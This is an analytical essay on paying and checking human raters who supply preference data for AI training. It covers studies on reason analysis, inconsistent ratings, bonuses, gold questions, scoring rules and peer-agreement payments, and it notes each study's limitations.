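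In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. The researchers think that looking for reasons drew attention to unhelpful criteria. Rating every attribute seems to have made students' judgments more moderate, so that they distinguished less between courses. Buyers of preference data often ask for ratings on several dimensions, as Feng and colleagues did with their physicians. That may help when a rater might otherwise forget to consider accuracy, but it could blur an overall preference that was clear beforehand.

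Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for judging people's jam preferences, because a student who prefers a different brand has not obviously made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and designed an experiment in which people later judged their own choices.

In one experiment, 43 female students saw five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon, and two photographs of cats with humorous captions. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters, and the experimenter unexpectedly offered each student one to take home, which she chose in private.

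Of those who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. Wilson and colleagues' explanation resembles the example of the letters. Someone may like a Monet without knowing why, and find it easier to write that a haystack is a dull subject than to explain what they like. They then adopt, for a while, the lower opinion of the painting that their written reasons imply.

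About 25 days later, the researchers phoned the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. Both groups had liked their chosen posters about equally before taking them home, so the difference seems to have emerged afterwards. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the written reasons faded and the students' original tastes returned.

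Part of the result does not fit this explanation well. Among students who took an art poster, those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied, although they had made the same kind of choice as nearly everyone in the other group. Perhaps some of them would otherwise have chosen the other painting, or listing a poster's faults made those faults harder to forget. With only 14 students in that category, the difference could also be due to chance.

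The experiment was small. The gap between 95% and 64% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 54 percentage points, so analysing reasons could have had a slight effect or a very large one. The jam study had only a few more participants than the poster study. The results of the three experiments support one another, but Wilson worked on all of them, so they are not independent confirmation.

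The experiments also don't show that quick preferences are better than slow ones. The researchers varied what people thought about, and the students in the poster study who didn't list reasons spent that time on an unrelated questionnaire. A rater could reread two condolence letters for ten minutes without listing any reasons. The experiments are more relevant to buyers who require a written justification for each choice as a check against careless clicking. In the ibuprofen comparison, the easiest reason to state is that one answer mentions kidney damage, and this is also the most important reason. With the letters, the easiest reason to state may not be the most important one.

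Knowledge may protect people from the effect. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of people who knew a lot. The less knowledgeable people more often gave reasons that conflicted with one another. An experienced editor might therefore be able to explain a preference between two letters without changing it.

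Reflection that brings in new facts is another case. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that seems useful but turns out to be full of errors. A student would presumably prefer recommendations from someone who had spent hours checking the sources to those from people who clicked "like" after a minute. The researchers tried to collect such judgments by asking scientists how useful particular papers were for their own research, but too few volunteers took part.

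### When the same rater gives different answers

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers in AI training data do not reflect any preference. They borrow the term non-attitude from survey research, where it means an answer given by someone who has no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

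A constructed preference contains more information than a non-attitude, which gives a developer nothing to learn from. A rater with a constructed preference weighs real considerations, but which ones they weigh depends on the occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

They propose a different test for each. To detect non-attitudes, the buyer shows a rater the same item again later. To detect constructed preferences, the buyer changes the wording but not the meaning. Reversing the order of two answers can reveal satisficing. None of these tests detects raters who understand the question differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently.

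The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges with the same model ratings at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as likely confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

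Repeating the item did not separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. One person rated a polite reply to a thank-you 100 and then 50. Another gave the same two scores to a response that offered cookbook advice instead of the requested story. The researchers called the first case a non-attitude and the second a constructed preference. They told the cases apart by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which they acknowledge is a matter of interpretation. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, their proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are overall.

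The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Three pairs of requests seemed to have the same meaning in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Some of these differences could be reasonable. Raters scored the first reactor request 15 points higher on average, perhaps because its explicit mention of ignoring alarms seemed worse. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The paper also reports that 36% of ratings of similar requests differed by at least 15 points. But more than half of the ratings in that calculation came from pairs in which the researchers expected one request to score higher. When they took this into account, they classified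 11.6% as strongly inconsistent.

More thought would help in only some of these cases. It won't give a rater a deep preference about a reply to "Hello", and the buyer would do better not to ask. One person in PRISM scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Thinking longer might have helped that rater decide whether the neutrality was fair or evasive, but the buyer could also have settled that question with an instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, so paying for closer attention would probably not eliminate them.

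### Removing inconsistent raters

An alternative is to discard the work of raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this would change the verdicts as well as reduce the noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

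That figure may combine two comparisons. In their simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The sum, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the figure was calculated this way, removing the inconsistent raters alone would change the verdict on about 11% of requests. Some verdicts near the threshold would also differ between any two panels.

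The consistency measure in this analysis is a poor guide to careful judgment. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Suppose one rater gives 10 to a mild privacy question and 90 to a serious one, while another gives both 90. If their scores vary equally across other themes, the first rater looks less consistent, even though they may have made the finer distinction. This could partly explain why "consistent" raters seemed stricter, since the scores of someone who rates everything in a theme near the top of the scale vary little within that theme.

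Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. A buyer who tries it should at least check which way the verdicts move, because the filter may replace a mixed group of raters with a stricter one.

### What "better" could mean for a preference

Stability is the easiest standard to test. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add about $250. Preferences that change each time the buyer asks are a poor basis for training, but a stable preference can still be shallow. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a study by Hamby and Taylor in which the factors that lead to satisficing also raised measures of consistency. Thoughtful people may also change their minds for good reasons.

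A buyer might instead want informed preferences, the ones raters would still hold after learning the relevant facts. This is the natural standard for the video lecture, and it is a reason to pay raters for research. It helps less with the condolence letters. A rater might change their choice after learning that the bereaved family dislikes religious language, but two raters who know everything relevant about the family can still disagree about which letter is kinder.

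The buyer could also show raters their quick and slow choices a month later and ask which should count. This lets raters decide whether reflection improved their judgment. But their answer may depend on how the buyer asks. If raters have to explain their answer, reasons that are easy to state may again have too much influence.

Finally, a good preference might be one that predicts satisfaction. The students in the poster study had to live with what they chose, so Wilson and colleagues could telephone them and ask how they felt about it. People who rate AI answers usually don't live with the results. A rater can prefer the friendly ibuprofen answer, collect the fee and never take either drug. To test the rater's judgment, the buyer would have to follow up with the people who use the answers, and even their satisfaction may be misleading, because a patient may be grateful for the friendly answer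 for weeks before the kidney damage becomes apparent.

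## Bonuses for correct answers

A pharmacist can determine once which ibuprofen answer is better, so the buyer doesn't have to follow patients for months to find out. The buyer can then pay a bonus to every rater who chooses the answer with the warning. Premise 5, that the buyer can recognise and reward good judgment, is easiest to satisfy when somebody already knows the right answer. Even then, a bonus improves the work only if raters can do better by trying harder and think the bonus is worth the trouble.

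### Where bonuses helped

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho and colleagues tested bonuses on four kinds of task on Mechanical Turk. Every task paid 50 cents, and the bonus was usually a dollar.

| Task | What earned the bonus | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos in an article | Finding 75% of the typos that other workers found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Saying whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical | 80% right | More right answers than under any other pay scheme |
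| Copying two pages of handwriting | 90% of the words right on one page | No clear effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right on five of ten clips | No effect detected |

The two failures seem to have different causes. Workers copied 95% of the handwriting correctly without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. On the page that the researchers had chosen for its difficulty, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers had more room to improve on the speech clips, where they got only 75% of the words right, but no version of the bonus helped. They probably couldn't make out the others however hard they listened.

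Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by working harder. Among workers who had no bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in one task and 0.17 more correct picture pairs in another. Time spent was not significantly related to quality on the other two tasks. They therefore suggest that a buyer first run a small pilot at a flat fee and check whether workers who take longer do better.

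The pilot is cheap, but four tasks are little evidence for a general rule, and time is an imperfect measure of effort. If people also slow down when they are stuck, a pilot can miss a real benefit from trying harder. The ibuprofen comparison would probably pass the test with raters who can understand a drug reference. The probability puzzles that Enke and colleagues set in Nairobi would probably fail it, since even a bonus of a month's income barely improved the answers.

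The size of the bonus mattered in the typo task. Five cents made no noticeable difference. Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, though the gains shrank as the bonus grew. This may explain why Yin and colleagues saw no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents. Even their smallest bonus was four times the base pay of one cent, and they had no group without a bonus for comparison.

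The threshold for earning the bonus mattered less. Workers improved by about the same amount whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found, but a threshold of 100% produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

A bonus for finding 5 typos backfired. Workers with that target found about 0.8 fewer typos than workers with no bonus, and 1.9 fewer than workers whose target was 25% of the typos that others found. The 25% target could never be more than five, because there were only 20 typos. Workers given the 5-typo target may have taken the low number as a sign of how little was enough. Buyers may get better results if they base a bonus on comparison with answers that raters can't see.

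### The penalty workers already expect

In the typo experiment, giving every worker an extra dollar regardless of quality also raised the number of typos found by 1.3. This conflicts with most of the experiments on flat pay. Ho and colleagues attribute the increase to workers' fear of rejection. Workers seldom know how bad their work would have to be for the buyer to refuse to pay, and a larger payment gives them more to lose.

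To test this, the researchers promised some workers their base pay if they found a single typo, and put one within the first two lines. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it.

The researchers' model of a worker's choice adds these beliefs to the usual economic account, in which a worker weighs pay against effort. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

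p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the worker's cost of producing quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of how likely they are to receive each payment.

Suppose checking the ibuprofen claim takes time and effort that a rater values at 60 cents, and raises the chance of a bonus from 50% to 90%. If the rater will receive the base fee either way, checking is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds $1.50, because 40% of $1.50 is 60 cents. If the rater also believes that checking raises the chance of receiving a $1 base fee from 80% to 100%, checking is worth another 20 cents, and any bonus over $1 is enough. A five-cent bonus would add only two cents to the value of checking.

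The model does not fit all of the data. It predicts that once a worker's pay is safe, the amount no longer affects quality. But the reported differences imply that, among workers with the guarantee, the unconditional dollar still raised the number of typos found by about 1.5. Those workers may not have fully trusted the guarantee, or they may have been grateful for the dollar. Pleasant surprise is an unlikely explanation, because a surprise dollar worked no better in the picture experiment than one announced beforehand, but people can also feel grateful for good pay they expected.

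The bonus was still the better deal for a buyer who can check the work. It produced about the same improvement as the unconditional dollar, at an average cost of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

### Clear rules and a bonus

A rater who doesn't know what the buyer counts as correct can't earn a bonus by trying harder. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) varied both the instructions and the pay. They asked 307 people on Prolific to judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether each entrance was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair.

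One group received detailed rules that required a step-free entrance, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres, and required a handrail on any ramp. A second group received an incomplete version of the rules. The third received only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus. The researchers would pick ten of a person's answers at random and pay the bonus if at least eight were right.

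This is a sensible way to set a bonus, because nobody can tell which answers will count. Someone who is right 75% of the time has a 53% chance of passing, while someone who is right 85% of the time has an 82% chance and so earns 88 pence more on average. Someone who tosses a coin for every photograph has about a 5% chance of passing.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
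| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus (all instructions) | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus (all instructions) | 80.1% | 3.14 |

People with a bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph and made 9% fewer errors, which raised their accuracy by about two percentage points. Detailed rules reduced errors by 43% and added 15% to the time. The group with both the rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at 87.5% according to the paper's abstract and 86.7% according to its results section. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people who had the rules.

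The bonus was generous for a task that took less than five minutes on average, so a larger one would probably not have achieved much more. (Laux and colleagues give the base pay as £4.50 for the whole task in one place and £4.50 an hour in another.)

The advantage of the rules is partly built into the experiment, because the researchers defined the correct answers by the same rules they showed to one group. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, and the answer key would count that as an error. The experiment therefore shows that rules help people give the answer the buyer considers correct. That is useful if the buyer's rules are good, as they may well be here, since the researchers drew on German building codes.

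### Hidden questions with known answers

Laux and colleagues knew all 100 correct answers. A buyer who knows only a few has to base the bonus on the questions with known answers, called gold questions. This works only if raters take as much care over the other questions, and they have no reason to if they can tell which questions are gold.

Raters can spot a gold question if it looks different from the others, for example because it tells them to select the first answer, or if its answer is unusually obvious. They may also recognize it from earlier work, because a buyer with few gold questions has to reuse them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, warn that workers can flag gold questions and use browser plugins to alert one another.

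Good gold questions are expensive, so it is tempting to reuse them. If three pharmacists each charge $25 to settle one drug comparison, the question costs $75. Using it with 100 raters lowers the cost to 75 cents per rater, but it also means that 100 people have seen the question.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analysed contracts that pay a fixed bonus to raters who pass a test made of gold questions. They reuse the model from *How Humans Help LLMs*, in which a rater sometimes answers by flipping a coin. They point out that raters who understand the test will adjust their behaviour to it.

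Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a rater gets 90% of the gold questions right with full care and 85% with a little less.

| Gold questions | Chance of passing at 90% accuracy | Chance of passing at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Relaxing lowers the rater's chance of a bonus by 11 percentage points with ten gold questions and by almost nothing with 400. A longer test measures the rater's accuracy more precisely, but it also lets the rater aim just above the pass mark without much risk.

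Adding gold questions helps a buyer less when raters adjust their care to the test. If raters took a fixed amount of care, the chance that a good rater fails by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the test grew. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when raters respond to the test and the buyer adjusts it to keep their care at the desired level, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions then reduces it by a little more than half. With a long test, the buyer can set the pass mark close to the accuracy it wants and should expect raters to reach about that accuracy, but not exceed it.

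A buyer could instead pay a small sum for each gold question a rater answers correctly. A rater whose accuracy fell from 90% to 85% would then lose 5% of the maximum bonus, however long the test was. The researchers note that these payments depend less on luck but give the buyer less control over how careful raters choose to be.

They recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred, that have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They find these by using a reward model to pick the comparisons it is most confident about, and suggest that human experts could then review the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about.

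Expert review is important because a reward model may have learned to score answers by appearance. If so, its most confident comparisons could be ones where the better answer also looks better, so a rater who only glances at them will pass. The ibuprofen comparison is a good gold question because the better-looking answer is wrong. A reward model trained on hasty clicks might never select this comparison, or might select it with the wrong answer marked as correct.

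Liu, Cai and colleagues also tried their method on 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. Half of the participants saw gold questions that looked like all the others, and the rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response. In the first group, those who passed got 92% of the other seven pairs right and those who failed got 81%. In the second group, the figures were 90% and 83%.

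The researchers conclude that gold questions that look like ordinary ones are better for identifying careful raters. That is plausible, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference between an 11-point gap and a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Showing raters the answers

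A buyer can also reveal the correct answer after a rater has responded to a gold question. The question is then no longer secret, but the rater may learn something. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared this "visible gold" with several pay schemes on a task in which Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph, which had between 1 and 14. The score measured how closely a worker's boxes matched the correct ones, with zero for each missed face.

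| Scheme | Average score | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay of 16 cents for up to seven faces, 44 cents for more | 73.7 | 183 |
| 4 cents per face, set beforehand | 69.1 | 227 |
| 4 cents per photograph plus a bonus for further correct faces | 59.5 | 243 |
| Visible gold with a warning for poor work | 75.5 | 168 |
| Visible gold with a bonus for good work | 74.7 | 194 |
| Visible gold, improved version | 79.3 | 168 |

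The bonus for workload did the most harm of any pay scheme, although it offered about the same money per face as the others. It was meant to reward the extra effort that crowded photographs require. The researchers suspect that workers were unwilling to do a lot of work for a low advertised fee and the promise of a later bonus. In terms of Ho and colleagues' model, the workers may have thought they were unlikely to receive the bonus even if they did well. A four-cent task may also have attracted different people.

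Regular feedback on gold questions improved scores slightly, and the researchers found no significant difference between backing it with bonuses and backing it with warnings. Scores improved more under a revised version that showed workers a running score, paid bonuses at two levels of quality, gave another gold question to anyone who failed one, and blocked anyone who failed three in a row and had a low average. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear which ones mattered. Blocking the worst workers would raise the average score even if nobody else improved.

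The small differences are also less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Only 24 people worked in the fixed-pay group, and the tests treated their many submissions as if they were independent.

Feedback might help with the ibuprofen comparison because a rater who chooses the friendly answer and then sees why it was dangerous may start checking other drug claims. With a bonus alone, the rater might never find out why they didn't receive it.

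### Paying for a stated probability

A rater who is 51% sure that the answer with the warning is better gives the same click as one who is certain. The buyer could instead ask for a probability and pay more the closer it is to the truth. A common formula for this is the quadratic scoring rule:

payment = M × (1 − (outcome − stated probability)²)

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and M is the largest possible payment. If M is $1, a rater who says a statement is 90% likely to be true earns 99 cents if it is true and 19 cents if it is false.

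Under this formula, raters earn the most on average when they report their true confidence. A rater who is 90% sure can expect 91 cents from saying 90%, 90 cents from saying 100%, and 87 cents from saying 70%.

It gives less reason to think. A rater who knows nothing and says 50% earns 75 cents whatever the truth is. If thinking moves the rater's belief from 50% to p, it raises expected pay by

M × (p − 0.5)²

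Moving from 50% to 90% is therefore worth 16 cents. If the rater values the effort of thinking at 20 cents, they will skip it and honestly report 50%. The buyer would have to raise M above $1.25 to make the effort worthwhile. Moving from 50% to 60% is worth only one cent, so raters have almost no reason to work on comparisons where thought helps only a little. Under this rule, raters who find thinking burdensome would give the 50% answers that Evans and colleagues wanted to discourage.

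A plain $1 bonus for choosing the right answer does better here, because the same thinking raises the rater's chance of being right from 50% to 90% and so adds 40 cents to the expected bonus. At 90% accuracy, the buyer pays an average of 90 cents with the plain bonus and 91 cents with the other scheme, but learns nothing about the rater's confidence from the plain bonus.

The safe 75 cents may also lead people who dislike risk to report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe. Economists have dealt with this by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then tell the truth.

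Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested that version on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or a blue urn. Participants saw the probability that the urn was red, such as 8 in 10, and then reported how likely they thought red was. For this first report, they only had to repeat the number on the screen. Later reports in each round required them to learn from coloured balls drawn from the urn. The prize was $8, and the instructions told everyone that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

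One group also saw exactly how each report would affect their chances. In this group, 41.5% of first reports differed from the number on the screen, compared with 21.7% in a group without those details. When the true probability was not 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%.

When participants could see the details, their false reports tended to move towards 50%. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 80% gives a 96% chance of the prize when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue. Reporting 70% gives a 91% chance when it is red and 51% when it is blue. This lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, and some participants apparently liked the protection against bad luck. One explained a series of 50% answers by writing that "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

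Confusion was part of the problem. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards 50%, but 32.5% of reports were still false. Another group, which learned how the payments worked only from feedback after each round, made false reports 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two. If a buyer keeps the formula from regular raters, they may therefore soon work it out from their pay.

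*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but only by reanalysing the original data, with no new participants. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review other experiments and conclude that the most popular payment rules for stated beliefs discourage truthful answers.

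Buyers still have reason to pay for accuracy. The students who saw no details could also win $8, and most of them reported truthfully. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reports of beliefs were better than unpaid ones. A buyer could tell raters that honest reports pay best and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students who saw no details asked for them.

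A rater can also express doubt by skipping a question. *Double or Nothing* (2014), by Shah and Zhou, describes payment rules that allow this. In a simple version, each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the rater's bonus, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and a skip leaves it unchanged. If a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 4/3, answering raises the expected bonus only if the rater is more than 75% sure.

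That calculation assumes that raters try to maximise their average pay, which many of the Pittsburgh students did not do. Shah and Zhou defend this assumption by arguing that crowd workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon average out. The students were paid for only two of their thirty reports, so they had more reason to avoid risk. A full-time rater might behave more as the theory predicts, though one who depends on the money could also be more cautious.

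### When the answer key needs experts

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how expensive reliable answers can be. Rein and colleagues made it for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that may come to know more than they do, though it is now also a standard test of the systems. Specialists wrote the questions, which were meant to require more than a web search. They could earn bonuses for questions that other specialists answered correctly and skilled outsiders got wrong, and the people answering could earn bonuses for correct answers.

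According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders spent more than 30 minutes on average, with full access to the web, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised their mistakes.

Every group was offered a bonus, so these results can't show how much the bonuses helped. They do show that money, time and a search engine together could not replace expertise on questions designed to require it. A bonus for correct answers would be wasted on raters without that expertise, and could even be harmful if it attracted confident ones.

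If a buyer wants to use a hard comparison as a gold question and a second specialist disagrees with the one who wrote the answer, the buyer has to find out who is wrong before paying anyone a bonus. GPQA's strictest subset keeps only 198 of the 448 questions, those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders answered wrongly. The hours that specialists spend writing and checking gold questions could instead go to the comparisons the buyer needs judged.

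A buyer can reduce this cost by making gold questions from a good answer and a copy with an important sentence removed, such as a warning about kidney damage. The buyer then knows the correct choice without asking experts which of two existing answers is better. But raters who see many such pairs may learn to look for the missing sentence and stop checking for other kinds of errors.

### Where the answer key ends

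The contract that Liu, Cai and colleagues analysed pays for care on gold questions and relies on raters taking the same care over everything else. This is reasonable when a batch contains only drug questions, any of which could be gold. But if the batch also includes pairs of condolence letters, raters can guess that the buyer has no answer key for the letters. They can then check every drug claim, rate the letters carelessly and still collect the full bonus.

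The buyer could hide gold questions among the letters too, for example by including a letter that gives the wrong name for the person who died. A rater who wants the bonus would then have to read every letter. But noticing a wrong name doesn't require judging which of two decent letters is kinder, so the bonus gives raters no reason to make that judgment carefully. It might even draw their attention from tone to names and dates.

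If the buyer marks one of two decent letters as correct and pays a bonus for choosing it, raters have a reason to work out what the buyer likes. They would learn this faster if they could see the gold answers. Their answers would become more consistent and earn more bonuses, but the buyer would be paying them to repeat its own preferences.

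## Paying for judgments that have no correct answer

Nobody has an answer key for the condolence letters, so to reward careful judgment the buyer has to compare each choice with another, made either by the same rater at a different time or by other raters. Several payment rules do this. They test premise 5, that the buyer can recognise and reward good judgment, more severely than gold questions do, because gold questions have known answers.

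### Agreement with one's earlier self

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues recommend showing raters some comparisons twice to see whether they give the same answer, because this check doesn't penalise unusual tastes. Someone who prefers plain letters should prefer them both times, whatever other people think.

In their model, a rater who takes care over a comparison chooses according to a preference probability, and a rater who doesn't flips a coin. Suppose a careful rater would choose the plainer letter nine times in ten, deciding independently each time.

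| How often the rater takes care | Chance of choosing the plainer letter | Same answer twice, if care varies between showings | Same answer twice, if care is the same at both showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Half the time | 70% | 58% | 66% |
| Never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column follows Liu and colleagues' own definition, which is

self-agreement = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

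Here η is the share of comparisons the rater takes care over, and δ/2 is how often a careful rater gives two different answers (18% in the example, so δ is 0.36). The formula assumes that a rater who thinks about the letters the first time also thinks about them the second time. That seems right for someone who skims every long pair, but a rater who gets tired during the day may think about a pair in the morning and answer at random in the afternoon. If such a rater takes care half the time and gives matching answers 58% of the time, the formula gives an η of only 25%.

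The 90% in the example is the chance that one wavering person will prefer a particular answer each time they compare the two, so even a rater who is always careful agrees with their own earlier choice only 82% of the time. In the paper, the preference probability describes how a whole population would divide over two answers. A rater with a firm opinion could be in the minority of that population and still make the same choice every time.

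A buyer can't tell how careful a rater is without knowing how often careful raters contradict themselves. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same side in 68% of repeated comparisons. The formula implies that they judged 36% of the comparisons carefully if careful raters never contradict themselves, and 56% if careful raters do so 18% of the time.

### Self-checks, expert checks and bonuses

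The usual alternative is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and see how often the rater agrees. This works badly when opinions are divided. If the expert and a careful rater each have a 60% chance of choosing the plainer letter, they agree 52% of the time, while a rater who flips coins agrees with the expert 50% of the time. The buyer would need roughly 4,900 checks to tell those two raters apart reliably. A careful rater with tastes opposed to the expert's would agree less often than the coin-flipper.

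Liu and colleagues estimated the size of this problem for four sets of preference data. On three of them, even an ideal expert check would require inspecting 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to reduce its errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because its preferences were mostly clear. A rater might produce 1,000 comparisons a week, so the expert would have to redo a large part of the work, and the buyer might as well hire the expert to do the rating. Checking self-consistency generally required fewer inspected comparisons, and its advantage was largest where preferences were closest to even.

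The researchers calculated these figures without testing any raters. They mostly used reward models to estimate how people's preferences would split, and they had to assume how often careful raters contradict themselves. In one set of calculations, they assumed only 1% of the time. They report similar results for other values, but their own analysis implies that the advantage disappears if careful raters contradict themselves often enough, as people judging condolence letters may well do.

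The researchers also compared an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a mark, such as 40 matches out of 50, with a linear bonus that pays in proportion to the share of matches. Both cost the buyer more than paying for care directly would if the buyer could observe it, because pay depends partly on luck and risk-averse raters want compensation for that. Going from 100 repeated comparisons to 400 cuts this extra cost to a quarter of its original level with a linear bonus, but only to about 44% with an all-or-nothing bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues found the same slow improvement for gold questions.

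No other kind of bonus improves faster than a linear one as the number of checks grows. This result is about large numbers of checks, so it doesn't prove that a linear bonus is better for a buyer who can afford only twenty checks.

A linear bonus also pays raters for matches they get by luck. If the buyer offers $10 times the share of matches, the always-careful rater in the table earns $8.20 on average and the coin-flipper earns $5, so a rater gains $3.20 by always being careful instead of guessing.

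A rater who always picks the longer answer earns the full $10. This rater never contradicts an earlier choice, needs no time to think, and picks the dangerous ibuprofen answer every time it appears. The model doesn't cover such raters, because in the model careless raters choose at random. Reversing the order of the answers would expose a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who always picks the longer answer.

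Paying for self-consistency can even discourage raters from correcting their mistakes. Suppose a rater misses the kidney warning the first time and notices it the second. If the rater recognises the pair, repeating the wrong answer pays better than correcting it. Self-consistency helps identify people who click at random, but it becomes less informative once raters know they are paid for it.

### Agreement with other raters

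Output agreement is the simplest rule that compares raters with one another. Each rater earns a bonus for giving the same answer as another rater chosen at random. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) traces the name to a game in which players scored points by agreeing on labels for images. The paper also studies a version that compares each rater with the majority of the others.

Output agreement can reward effort when careful people tend to reach the same conclusion. Suppose raters who check the ibuprofen claim are right 90% of the time, those who don't are right half the time, and checking takes effort that a rater values at 60 cents. If everyone else checks, a rater who checks will match a random peer 82% of the time, and one who guesses will match 50% of the time. Checking raises the chance of earning the bonus for a match by 32 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the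 bonus is more than about $1.88.

If only half of the others check, the rater gains just 16 points by checking, and the bonus has to exceed $3.75. If nobody else checks, no bonus is large enough, because a correct answer matches a coin flip only half the time, as a guess would. The bonus therefore works best on raters who already believe their peers are careful.

Comparing each rater with a majority reduces the bonus required. With five careful peers, the bonus needs to exceed only about $1.53, but the buyer has to collect six judgments of every comparison.

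A bonus for matching another rater works less well for the condolence letters. Suppose a rater prefers the plainer letter but expects 60% of other raters to prefer the longer one. The rater then expects to earn the bonus 40% of the time by answering honestly and 60% of the time by giving the opposite answer. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, state the condition for honesty under this scheme, called output agreement: raters must believe that a peer is more likely to share their view than to hold any other, and people who know they have unusual tastes don't believe this.

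Raters can also earn every bonus without reading anything if they all give the same answer every time. Liu and Chen acknowledge that colluding workers would do better this way than by doing the work, and their analysis doesn't rule it out.

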